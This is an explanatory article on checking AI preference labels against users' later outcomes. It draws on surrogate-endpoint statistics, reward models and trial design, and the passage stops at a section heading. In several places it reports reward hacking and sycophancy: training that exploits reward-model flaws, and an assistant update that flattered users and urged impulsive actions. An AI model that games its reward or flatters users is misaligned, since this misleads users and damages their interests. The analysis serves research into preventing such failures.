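# Tracking downstream user outcomes to validate AI preference labels

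## What preference labels are and what it would mean to check them against outcomes

A preference label is a recorded judgment that one AI output is better than another, or a score for a single output. Developers use these labels to train or evaluate AI systems. They shape much of how chat assistants such as ChatGPT respond, and recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or article) learn from similar signals, such as clicks and likes. The label nearly always comes before the consequences. For example, someone may choose between two answers about a tax problem, but the developer seldom learns whether the problem was solved. To check labels against outcomes, researchers follow users after the interaction, measure what happens to their health, money, work or well-being, and see whether the answers with better labels helped them more.

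### From a label to a trained system

Lambert's textbook on the main training method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes several ways of collecting preference labels. Most commonly, a paid annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks a preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point scale allows a tie, but an early scheme at the AI company Anthropic used eight points, which forces a choice. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. They also collect labels from users of their products, through a thumbs-up button or by showing two answers side by side. Increasingly, another AI model does the judging because it is cheaper. Lambert puts a human label at a dollar or more in 2026 and an AI label at under a cent, and neither price includes finding out what the user did next. His rule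 of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, and AI labels are the reverse.

Nobody can label every answer that a model writes during training, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to imitate the labels. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. The standard version rests on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

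$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score difference of zero gives even odds, a difference of one gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and a difference of two gives it 88%. Fitting means choosing the model's parameters to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, averaged over the dataset, where $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ is the one the rater rejected. Only differences between scores matter, so a high score does not mean that an answer is good, since the rater may have chosen it over a worse one when both were bad.

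The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. (Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly from the pairs.) Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward is a stand-in for what they want and training will exploit its flaws. Lambert recounts an Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained an assistant against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further increases in scores from the reward model used in training no longer came with increases in scores from the other. This comparison can reveal quirks of a single reward model, but it cannot detect a fault shared by all the labels, because both models learned from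 the same kind of label.

### Four labels for one answer

Suppose a man whose lower back has hurt for four months asks an assistant what to do. Answer A is warm and certain. It recommends resting, not lifting things, and taking a particular supplement, and it says the pain will clear within two weeks. Answer B is duller. It recommends staying active, building up exercises over several weeks, expecting bad days, and seeing a doctor promptly if numbness or weakness appears. Suppose B would serve him better.

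He reads both and prefers A, which promises an end to the pain. His preference is an immediate rating, a label he gives at the end of the interaction, before he has acted on either response.

A physiotherapist who has his history and half an hour to spare prefers B. Her preference is an informed-rater label, meaning that it comes from someone with more information, time or expertise than the ordinary user. She is still predicting the outcome, and she may know less than he does about some things, such as whether he will do the exercises.

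A third rater reads answer A together with a generated account of what happens next, in which the man pays for the supplement, rests for three weeks and gets stiffer. This rater marks A down. The rating is a hindsight-simulated label. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced this labeling method for training chatbots.

Finally, the man, who followed A, rates it again six weeks later. Unlike the other ratings, this one draws on how his back now feels. But he never finds out what B would have done for him, and backs also get better or worse for unrelated reasons. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected follow-up ratings with a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot conversation immediately and again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. The paper notes that the email doesn't prove that the user acted or that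 the chatbot caused anything.

All four are opinions about an answer, whereas a downstream outcome is a later result for the user, such as a pain score at twelve weeks or days off work. The two can disagree even when the user gives the rating after the outcome is known. For example, a man who recovers by following good advice may still rate it poorly because he found it curt.

### The chain from output to interest

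Several steps lie between an answer and the good it does:

output → belief → action → outcome → interest

Liang and colleagues set out most of this chain formally. After the conversation the user acts, the world responds, and the user's utility is the discounted sum

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t; \theta)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a_t$ is what the user does, $\theta$ stands for what the user cares about and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. (This $r$ is the user's own reward, not the reward model's score.) An immediate rating cannot depend on $U$, which has not happened yet. It depends on the utility that the rater expects, given what he or she believes when the conversation ends. The answer helped to form that belief. A system can therefore earn a higher rating in two ways, by improving the user's prospects or by improving the user's opinion of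 them.

That problem arises at the second link, belief, and it is why answer A wins. A more basic problem arises at the first link, where the rater may have no real view of the output at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They also point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, comforting to another and practical to a third, so each may be perfectly consistent while measuring something different. The greeting is an extreme case, and they accept that labels are probably sound where one answer is clearly better. In the first dataset they examined, 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items received scores at least 15 points apart from the same person, so scores were reasonably consistent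 for about four in five pairs.

At the action link, a rater tends to picture a user who follows the answer's advice, but people don't always do so. One participant in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues used a chatbot's travel itinerary to choose sights and hotels, then changed the schedule and consulted other services. An excellent exercise programme that nobody keeps up may do less good than a mediocre one that people follow, and we can't tell from the physiotherapist's label for B which kind of programme B is.

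Outcomes depend partly on luck. The man may recover after bad advice or get worse after good advice, so we can learn very little from one case. Attribution, or establishing how much of the outcome the AI output caused, requires comparing him with similar people who received something else. The measured outcome can also mislead. If his pain score fell because he gave up gardening, which he loved, a researcher who saw only the score would record a success.

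### What counts as a check

Validation here means testing whether a label predicts a separately measured criterion. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the standard term "criterion validity" for a correlation between an evaluation score and an external criterion, and calls it predictive when the criterion is performance in real deployment.

Outcomes need to be measured separately from preference labels because indicators that share a bias may agree for that reason alone, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out. If annotators, reward models and AI judges all favour long answers, their agreement is no evidence that long answers help users. Similarly, asking a user to rate an answer and then, on the next screen, to say whether it was useful measures the same impression twice. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) starts validation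 from observable criteria that the researcher specifies. It helps to specify them early, because with enough outcomes, some will correlate with any label by chance.

Whether a label picks the better of two answers is a separate question from whether a system trained on it leaves users better off, though the two are easy to confuse. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its list of validity types, between predictive validity (whether a measurement predicts relevant properties) and consequential validity (what follows from using it).

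A label can rank an assistant's ordinary answers well and still be a poor target for training. Suppose a rater's score is the true benefit of an answer plus a small bonus for confident tone. The label ranks ordinary answers well because they vary little in tone and a lot in benefit. But training moves the assistant towards whatever scores highest, and a confident tone is easy to add, so scores can rise without the answers becoming more beneficial.

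In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model using an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The signal was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Combined with other changes, though, it probably helped to produce a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The model did well in standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. In this case good ratings accompanied bad behaviour, but the report does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data or measure what happened to people who took the model's advice.

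Conversely, a label that is nearly useless for a single choice might still train a good system. If raters pick the better answer only 60% of the time but make their mistakes independently, a majority of 101 of them will be right about 98% of the time, and a reward model does something similar when it averages over many labels. This depends on the mistakes being independent, which they may not be. In a second dataset, of ratings for harmfulness, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, so their inconsistency skewed in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers say it is still unknown whether the filtered labels would train a better reward model.

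### What today's labels measure

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on what raters reward. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first said how much seven attributes of AI responses mattered to them, including factuality, safety and helpfulness. The participants then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and rated each response from 1 to 100, producing 29,347 rated responses from 21 models. Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, adjusted for which model wrote them, and estimated how many rating points were associated with each feature of the text.

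Length had the largest effect on scores, although the survey had never asked about it. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Similarity to the prompt, a rough measure of relevance, added 3.69 points, and lists and headings added 1.93, while the language of refusals and AI disclaimers lowered scores by 2.14. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05 points), even though participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

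Whether people reward what they say they want depends on how one measures the attribute. When Chen and colleagues used features of the text as proxies, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality, people who cared more about an attribute gave its proxy only 0.09 points more weight, which was indistinguishable from zero. The figure rose to 0.93 when they instead used other participants' impressions of each model, meaning that people who valued factuality did favour the models that others found factual.

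This is mildly reassuring about the raters' sincerity but much less so about the labels, because the raters' impressions themselves correlated with surface features. Participants perceived longer responses as more factual, and nobody in the analysis independently checked the facts. The median response was 57 words, though, so a longer answer may well contain more useful information, and preferring length could be sensible. The data are observational, the raters were crowdworkers in short sessions, and the models are now old. Most importantly, PRISM has no record of what anyone did with an answer, so it can show what ratings correlate with but not whether they were right.

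### Evidence that reaches the outcome

Simulations come closest to a clean test because the researcher specifies the user's true benefit and can see exactly where the label departs from it. They can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but not how often it happens to people. Measuring that requires studying people, preferably in randomised trials with follow-up. An intention-to-treat comparison, which covers everyone assigned to each version of a system whether or not they followed its advice, can establish that one version left users better off than another. It tests a label only if somebody also labelled the outputs, which many trials don't do. The choice of outcome also needs scrutiny, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against narrow proxies that are easy to score.

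Observing deployed chatbots gives researchers more realistic data but less control. They can see how users revise their ratings after they have acted, but without a comparison group they cannot tell what the AI caused. In long-term experiments on recommender systems, researchers can compare short-term signals with what users do weeks or months later. They often measure retention, meaning whether people still use the product, but people keep using many things that don't benefit them.

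If a label predicted outcomes well, developers would want to use it as a surrogate, an early measure used in place of a later outcome that is slow or expensive to observe. Using it this way requires more than a correlation between the label and the outcome.

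## The statistics of using a label to stand in for an outcome

Medical researchers have long relied on surrogate endpoints because survival, the outcome that matters most, can take years to observe. A cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink, and a heart trial may measure heart rhythm. In AI development, a preference label similarly stands in for user outcomes, so the statistics of surrogate endpoints apply to it almost unchanged.

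### The heart-rhythm drugs

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes these beats as a risk factor for cardiac death that doctors often treated with drugs. The researchers' Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the beats prevented sudden death. They randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, and enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drug could suppress, so the treatment worked for everyone in the trial as judged by the surrogate, suppression of the beats.

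After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs early and could not say how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

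People with extra beats did die more often than people without them, which was the reason for the treatment. But that comparison didn't show whether patients would live longer if a drug took the beats away. If satisfied users of an AI assistant fare better than dissatisfied ones, a developer who concludes that a more satisfying assistant will leave users better off is making the same kind of inference.

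### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition under which the inference is safe. He wanted a surrogate for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint, as *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, recounts. Write $W$ for the version of the assistant that a user gets, $S$ for the label and $Y$ for the later outcome. The label must predict the outcome, and in addition

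$$Y \perp W \mid S$$

which means that $Y$ is independent of $W$ given $S$. Once we know how a user rated an answer, learning which version wrote it must not change our prediction of how that user will fare. Satisfied users of the old version and satisfied users of the new one must have the same prospects, and so must the dissatisfied users of each.

Any effect that bypasses the label breaks this condition. For example, an answer might include a warning about mixing two medicines. The user hardly notices the warning and doesn't reward it, but it keeps him out of hospital.

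A label can also fail as a stand-in for an outcome when the two share a cause, even if a change to the AI affects the outcome only through the label. People with easy problems, for example, tend to be satisfied and tend to succeed. If a new version also satisfies people with hard problems, its satisfied users will have harder problems on average than the old version's, so they will be less likely to succeed despite giving the same rating.

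*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard. It is also awkward to test, because the developer needs the version, the label and the outcome for the same people, and could use the same data to measure the version's effect on the outcome directly. If the test finds no remaining effect of the version once the label is accounted for, the sample may have been too small to detect one.

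### How flattery can raise satisfaction and lower success

Take 1,000 users and give half of them, chosen at random, plain answers and the other half flattering ones.

| Version | Satisfied users who do well | Other users who do well | All users who do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 150 of 250 (60%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Flattering | 180 of 400 (45%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 205 of 500 (41%) |

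Within each version, satisfied users are 20 points more likely to do well than other users. Flattery raises the share of users who are satisfied from 50% to 80%, but lowers the share of all users who do well from 50% to 41%. A developer who had only the ratings would release the flattering version, and one who had also checked the ratings against outcomes within either version would do so with more confidence.

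The nine-point loss combines a 6-point gain with a 15-point loss. The flattering version satisfies 30 more users in every hundred, which would raise overall success by 6 points if each of them became 20 points more likely to do well. But at either level of satisfaction, users of the flattering version are 15 points less likely to do well than users of the plain one, a difference that Prentice's criterion requires to be zero.

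The criterion would fail even if flattery were harmless. Suppose flattery made 150 of the 250 dissatisfied users satisfied, at random, without changing anyone's results. Those 150 would still do well 40% of the time, so success among satisfied users would fall from 60% to 52.5%, while overall success stayed at 50%. Satisfaction would rise by 30 percentage points with no benefit to users. Flattery would have to do some harm to lower success to 41%, perhaps by persuading people not to check a bad plan.

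Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and showed that several formal definitions of a surrogate do not rule it out. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* cites the heart-rhythm drugs as a notable example.

Such reversals may not be common. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Most of them thought that the short-run and long-run effects of a product change rarely had opposite signs. At Netflix, decisions made at two weeks and at two months agreed in 95% of experiments. This is evidence against assuming the worst, but the short-run measure was often an early reading of the long-run one, such as a user's active days in the first week and six months later. A rating of an answer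 is much less directly related to a user's health or income. The experts also listed exceptions, including changes to how a platform weighs the quality of content, and a flattering assistant seems more like one of those.

### Agreement between people and agreement between experiments

A doctor who wants to know which patients are likely to relapse can use any measure that separates them from the others. But a developer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs to know whether the version with better labels will also produce better outcomes. The relevant evidence is a collection of past experiments that measured effects on both labels and outcomes.

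These two kinds of evidence can conflict. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 randomised breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients. The surrogate was pathological complete response, meaning no invasive cancer remains in the tissue surgeons remove after drug treatment. Patients who reached it relapsed, died or had similar setbacks at 0.44 times the rate of those who didn't, which is a strong association. But a treatment's effect on complete responses explained only 3% of the variation between trials in its effect on those later events ($R^2 = 0.03$, 95% interval 0 to 0.25).

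Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, was a much better surrogate in eight trials of treatment after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer. The effect on it explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival. A surrogate can therefore meet the standard, but it may not continue to. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed had an $R^2$ of 0.98 across ten trials, but 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the $R^2$ fell because more treatments had become available to patients whose disease had progressed.

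They also point out that doctors act on surrogates. A patient who responds poorly to the first treatment may get a more aggressive one, which narrows the difference in survival. Similarly, a chatbot user who finds an answer useless may go to a doctor and end up better off than one who was satisfied with an equally useless answer.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this reasoning to products built on language models. For each past change $i$, such as a new prompt or a new model, let $\tau_{S,i}$ be its effect on the evaluation score and $\tau_{Y,i}$ its effect on the outcome, as a large enough A/B test (a randomised experiment on live users) would measure it. What the developer needs is the relationship between these effects across comparable changes, which one can summarise as

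$$R^2 = \mathrm{Corr}(\tau_S, \tau_Y)^2$$

Schultzberg proves that whether score gains predict outcome gains across experiments is logically independent of Prentice's criterion. The criterion can hold within every experiment while score gains carry no information about outcome gains, because the link between score and outcome may differ from one experiment to the next. The effects on score and outcome can also match exactly in every experiment even though the criterion fails in all of them.

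Even a fairly good $R^2$ is of limited use. Schultzberg gives the example of a hypothetical customer-support agent with an $R^2$ of 0.6, whose developer will tolerate a 10% risk that a change released on its score alone fails to help customers. With typical noise in the scores, the developer could release changes that raised the score by at least 2.94 percentage points and drop those that lowered it by at least 3.02. The developer would then release 14% of changes, drop 6%, and still need an A/B test for the other 80%.

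$R^2$ is hard to estimate from past experiments. Noise makes good surrogates look worse than they are. In the same example, random error in the two measured effects would make the true 0.6 look like 0.24 unless the analyst corrected for it. Pooling different kinds of change can instead make a surrogate look better than it is. Suppose model upgrades improve both ratings and outcomes, and small wording changes improve neither. The pooled data will show a strong relationship, even if ratings don't help predict which of two upgrades, or which of two wordings, leads to better outcomes. Schultzberg constructs a case in which two groups each have an $R^2$ of zero, but the pooled $R^2$ is 0.81.

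Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was clicks. After correction for noise, $R^2$ was 0.023. The fitted rule required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to release a headline without an A/B test, so every headline would have needed a test. Clarity was perhaps a poor surrogate for clicks, since a vague headline can attract them, and clicks are themselves a doubtful measure of benefit. But a developer could not have detected the problem from the judge's scores, which were quite precise.

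### The surrogate index

Few developers have a large collection of experiments with long follow-up. The surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed for evaluating social programmes, needs only one experiment and a separate dataset, though it makes stronger assumptions. The experiment records who received the treatment and some early measures, but not the eventual outcome. The separate dataset records the early measures and the outcome, but not the treatment. The method then has three steps:

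1. In the separate dataset, fit a model that predicts the outcome $Y$ from the early measures $S$ and background characteristics $X$. Call its prediction $\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s, X=x]$. This is the surrogate index.
2. Apply the model to everyone in the experiment, which gives each person a predicted outcome.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

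If the model is linear and the experiment is randomised, this amounts to multiplying the treatment's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in the prediction and adding up the results.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Treatment must be as good as random among people with the same background, which a randomised experiment guarantees. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogates, which is Prentice's criterion applied to the surrogates jointly. And the link between the surrogates and the outcome must be the same in both datasets. Athey and colleagues call this last assumption comparability and say researchers rarely state it. No test can detect a violation using only these two datasets.

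The flattering assistant shows how far off the estimate can be. Suppose a developer learned from users of the plain version that 60% of satisfied users and 40% of the others do well. The flattering version satisfies 80% of its users, so the index predicts a success rate of $0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 56\%$, which is six points higher than the plain version's rate, when the true rate is nine points lower.

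Combining several early measures can make the prediction more accurate. In one of Athey and colleagues' examples, an advertiser has learned from informative adverts that clicks predict purchases, and then tries clickbait. He will overestimate purchases if he looks only at clicks, but less so if he also looks at time spent on the website, because people who were tricked into clicking soon leave. An AI developer might similarly combine the rating with whether the user came back with the same problem.

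Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, where 5,445 people took part in a randomised trial, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set that result aside and tried to estimate it from early data, using 13,725 people in three other places to learn how early results relate to long-term ones. The index gave an estimate of 1.1 points with data from the first quarter and 6.1 points with data from the first six quarters. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's effect faded.

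This result is impressive, but the surrogates were mostly early measurements of the outcome itself, which made the problem much easier than predicting recovery from a thumbs-up. The comparability assumption also failed its test at six quarters, so the index was close to the truth despite a violated assumption. When Athey and colleagues stopped assuming that the surrogates carried the whole effect, the same data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

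Hidden shared causes are a particular worry when developers learn the index from ordinary usage records. As Sigerson and colleagues note, people who use a product a lot this week tend to keep using it, partly because they have free time. A new feature that increases use does not give people more free time, so an index learned from those records will tend to overstate the feature's long-term effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) adds that this can happen even when the feature affects the long-term outcome only through the early measures, and that in the worst case engagement rises while retention falls. The workshop's experts generally preferred surrogates learned from past experiments, but admitted that few platforms have enough experiments to learn from.

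The same assumptions apply when the early measure is a simulation. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) treats responses generated by a language model as a surrogate for those of real people. A calibration step using human data corrects simulated responses that are consistently too high or too low, but the responses must still capture the treatment's whole effect, and the calibration must still hold for the new treatment. A hindsight-simulated label must meet similar conditions to replace the real consequence.

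### Why training can undo a validated label

Training can undermine comparability because the new system's answers differ in kind from those on which the developer checked the label. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, stress that the relationship between score and outcome can fail to hold even when users ask the same questions, because the new system answers in a different style and the judge may be biased towards that style.

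*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a system has three possible answers and the reward is 60% true quality and 40% irrelevant appeal, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | True quality | Irrelevant appeal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Showy | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Suppose that before training the system gives the good and mediocre answers 49% of the time each and the showy one 2% of the time. The correlation between reward and quality is then 0.88, which would look excellent in a validation study. The developer then trains the system on the reward, gradually relaxing the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At first the good answer replaces the mediocre one, and average quality rises from 0.74 to about 0.86. With further training the showy answer replaces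 the good one because its reward is slightly higher, and average quality falls towards 0.40 even though average reward rises throughout.

Researchers have observed this rise and fall. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a stronger reward model's scores as the standard of truth. They found that optimising against an imperfect reward model could eventually lower those scores. This happened both when they trained the system and when they only generated many answers and kept the one the imperfect model scored highest.

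Optimising an imperfect label doesn't always make outcomes worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that training seeks out. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), picking the highest-scoring answers keeps working if exceptionally good answers are more common than exceptionally large errors in the score. If large errors are sufficiently common, the correlation between score and true goal among the top-scoring answers shrinks to zero or turns negative. An ordinary validation sample contains few extreme cases of either kind, so its correlation is a poor guide to which will happen.

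The developer therefore has to validate the label again on the new system's answers, with new outcomes. Landesberg and Narayan describe a simple procedure. Follow a small sample of the new system's users, subtract from each outcome $Y$ the value $f(S,X)$ that the old link predicted, and test whether the average difference is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\,Y - f(S,X)\,] = 0$$

If the link between the label and the outcome no longer holds, the developer must re-estimate it or stop using the label to predict how well users will do. In a test with 4,961 chatbot prompts, the old link held for three new versions of a system and failed, as it should have, for a deliberately unhelpful one. The test shows that the procedure can catch a broken link, but it provides no evidence about users' lives because its "outcome" was a rating by a stronger AI model.

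For the flattering assistant, the old link predicts a 56% success rate but the actual rate is 41%, an average error of 15 points. Following about 80 users would give the developer a roughly 80% chance of detecting an error that large. Detecting a three-point error would take about 2,000 users. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking separately at different levels of the predicted score when more depends on the answer.

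A system that has learned to exploit human raters will please new raters too, so new human ratings are not enough to validate preference labels. In the simulations by Liang and colleagues, satisfaction rose during training while users' true utility fell.

Developers still need to measure outcomes after a label has passed validation. Once they trust a label enough to release some changes without an A/B test, they measure outcomes only for the changes they are unsure about. The link between label and outcome can then weaken among the untested releases without anyone noticing. Schultzberg proposes choosing some of those releases at random and running the full experiment on them anyway.

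## Attributing outcomes to an AI answer despite delay and noise

To check a preference label against an outcome, a developer first needs to know how much of the outcome the AI answer caused. The easiest method is to ask users weeks later whether they took the advice and how things turned out, then compare those who took it with those who didn't. This comparison can be badly misleading even if everyone answers honestly.

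### Why people who follow advice do better anyway

Some of the best evidence comes from drug trials in which people who took their placebo reliably did better than people who didn't. In the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs that began enrolling patients in 1966, 2,787 men received a placebo. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) reports that the men who took it reliably had a five-year survival rate 10.9 percentage points higher than the men who didn't. The placebo is very unlikely to have caused this difference, so the two groups must have differed in other ways, such as how ill they were and how well they looked after themselves. Other trials show the same pattern. *The Relationship Between Bisphosphonate Adherence and Fracture* cites an analysis of eight trials in which people who took their placebo reliably died at a 44% lower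 rate. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites a study in which women who took less than 80% of their placebo had twice the rate of hip fractures of women who took more.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI advice. Someone who keeps up an exercise plan for six weeks probably has more time, more discipline or less pain than someone who gives up, and in a UK trial of personal advice from AI, people who followed the advice did better in both arms. *A causal model for longitudinal randomised trials with time-dependent non-compliance* notes that outcomes also influence compliance, as well as the reverse. A man whose back gets worse in the first week may stop exercising, so he counts as a non-follower and the plan looks more effective than it is among those who continued.

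Some people who appear to follow an AI's advice would have made the same choice without it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio, saw an AI recommendation and chose again. Their final distance from the recommendation depended mostly on their initial distance, and each extra unit of initial distance predicted 0.93 extra units of final distance. Counting everyone who ended up near the recommendation as a follower would credit the AI with decisions people had already made.

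### Randomising the answer or the model

Randomly assigning answers to users gives each group about the same proportion of careful, healthy and lucky people, so an intention-to-treat comparison is fair even without information about who followed the advice.

To test a label directly, a developer can take two acceptable answers to each question, have raters label both, show the user one at random and follow up. If the label is valid, users who got the preferred answer should do better on average. To test whether a system trained on the labels leaves people better off, the developer can instead assign each user a model version at random and keep them on it throughout.

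An intention-to-treat comparison averages over everyone who was offered the tool, including people who ignored it. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), only 38% of workers randomly given a licence for Microsoft's office assistant used it in an average week, and at some firms as few as 9% did. The averaged effect is the right number for deciding whether to buy licences, but it understates what the tool does for someone who uses it.

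Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 customer-service workers at the online retailer Alibaba, about half of whom received an AI assistant that suggested diagnoses and solutions during customer chats. Access to the assistant raised customers' immediate ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. It had no detectable effect on a rough measure of the outcome, the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, which was 38%. The outcome may have had little room to improve, though, because the assistant could not change which refunds or exchanges the workers had authority to offer.

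The workers could ignore the suggestions, and 18% of those with access never used them, so Ni and colleagues also estimated the effect of use. Going from never using the suggestions to using them in every chat had an estimated effect of 0.184 rating points, about four times the effect of having access.

### From the effect of an answer to the effect of an action

That second estimate relies on the logic of a randomised encouragement design. *Identifying culture as cause* explains the design with the example of a headache pill. Researchers can't force anyone to take the pill, but they can send daily reminders to a random half of the participants. Participants still choose whether to take it, but because chance decides who gets the reminders, any difference between the two halves must come from the reminders. An AI answer is also a kind of encouragement, since the user decides whether to act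 on it.

Suppose that 2,000 people ask an assistant about poor sleep. Half get answer A at random and half get answer B. Both answers recommend the same bedtime routine, but A begins with an easy first step. The routine is taken up by 40% of those who get B and 60% of those who get A, and three months later 50% and 53% respectively are sleeping well. In each thousand people, A has produced 200 more who act and 30 more who sleep well:

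$$\frac{0.53 - 0.50}{0.60 - 0.40} = \frac{0.03}{0.20} = 0.15$$

Each action that A caused therefore raised the chance of sleeping well by 15 percentage points, if the answer affects sleep only through that action. The following hidden groups would produce exactly these results.

| Group | Share of users | Sleep well after B | Sleep well after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would act on either answer | 40% | 70% | 70% |
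| Would act on A only | 20% | 40% | 55% |
| Would act on neither | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 53% |

Among the people who got A, 65% of those who took up the routine sleep well, compared with 35% of the rest. This 30-point gap is twice the real effect of 15 points, because most of the people who took up the routine slept better to begin with. The 15-point effect also describes only the middle group, so we don't know what the routine would do for the 40% whom neither answer persuaded.

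*An introduction to instrumental variable assumptions, validation and estimation* sets out three assumptions behind the calculation. The encouragement must change behaviour, it must share no causes with the outcome (randomisation ensures this), and it must affect the outcome only through the behaviour. Answer A must also not deter people who would have acted on B, or the ratio will mix the effects of starting and abandoning the routine.

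The assumption that the answer works only through the action is the hardest to defend for an AI answer, because a few paragraphs of text can affect people in many ways. Answer A might reassure people, which could help them sleep whether or not they adopt the routine. It might mention coffee, and some people might then drink less of it. Or it might explain the routine better, so that people who would have adopted it anyway do it properly. Suppose the better explanation adds 5 points for the 40% who would act on either answer. It then accounts for 2 of the 3 points between A and B, and the true effect of an induced action is 5 points rather than 15.

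*Developing a Digital Marketplace for Family Planning* acknowledges that no direct test of this assumption exists. Ni and colleagues checked it indirectly by looking at workers who had the assistant but never used it, and found no significant effect on them. That is reassuring, although a small effect is easy to miss in a small group. How researchers define the action also matters. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) used randomly assigned Copilot licences to estimate the effect of regular use, defined as use in at least half of the weeks. If using Copilot in a third of the weeks also helps, the calculation credits that benefit to the regular users.

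The 3-point difference between A and B doesn't depend on any of this. It is the number to use for deciding whether a label picked the better answer. The 15-point figure helps explain the difference and can show whether the advice was weak or people just didn't take it.

### What happens without randomisation

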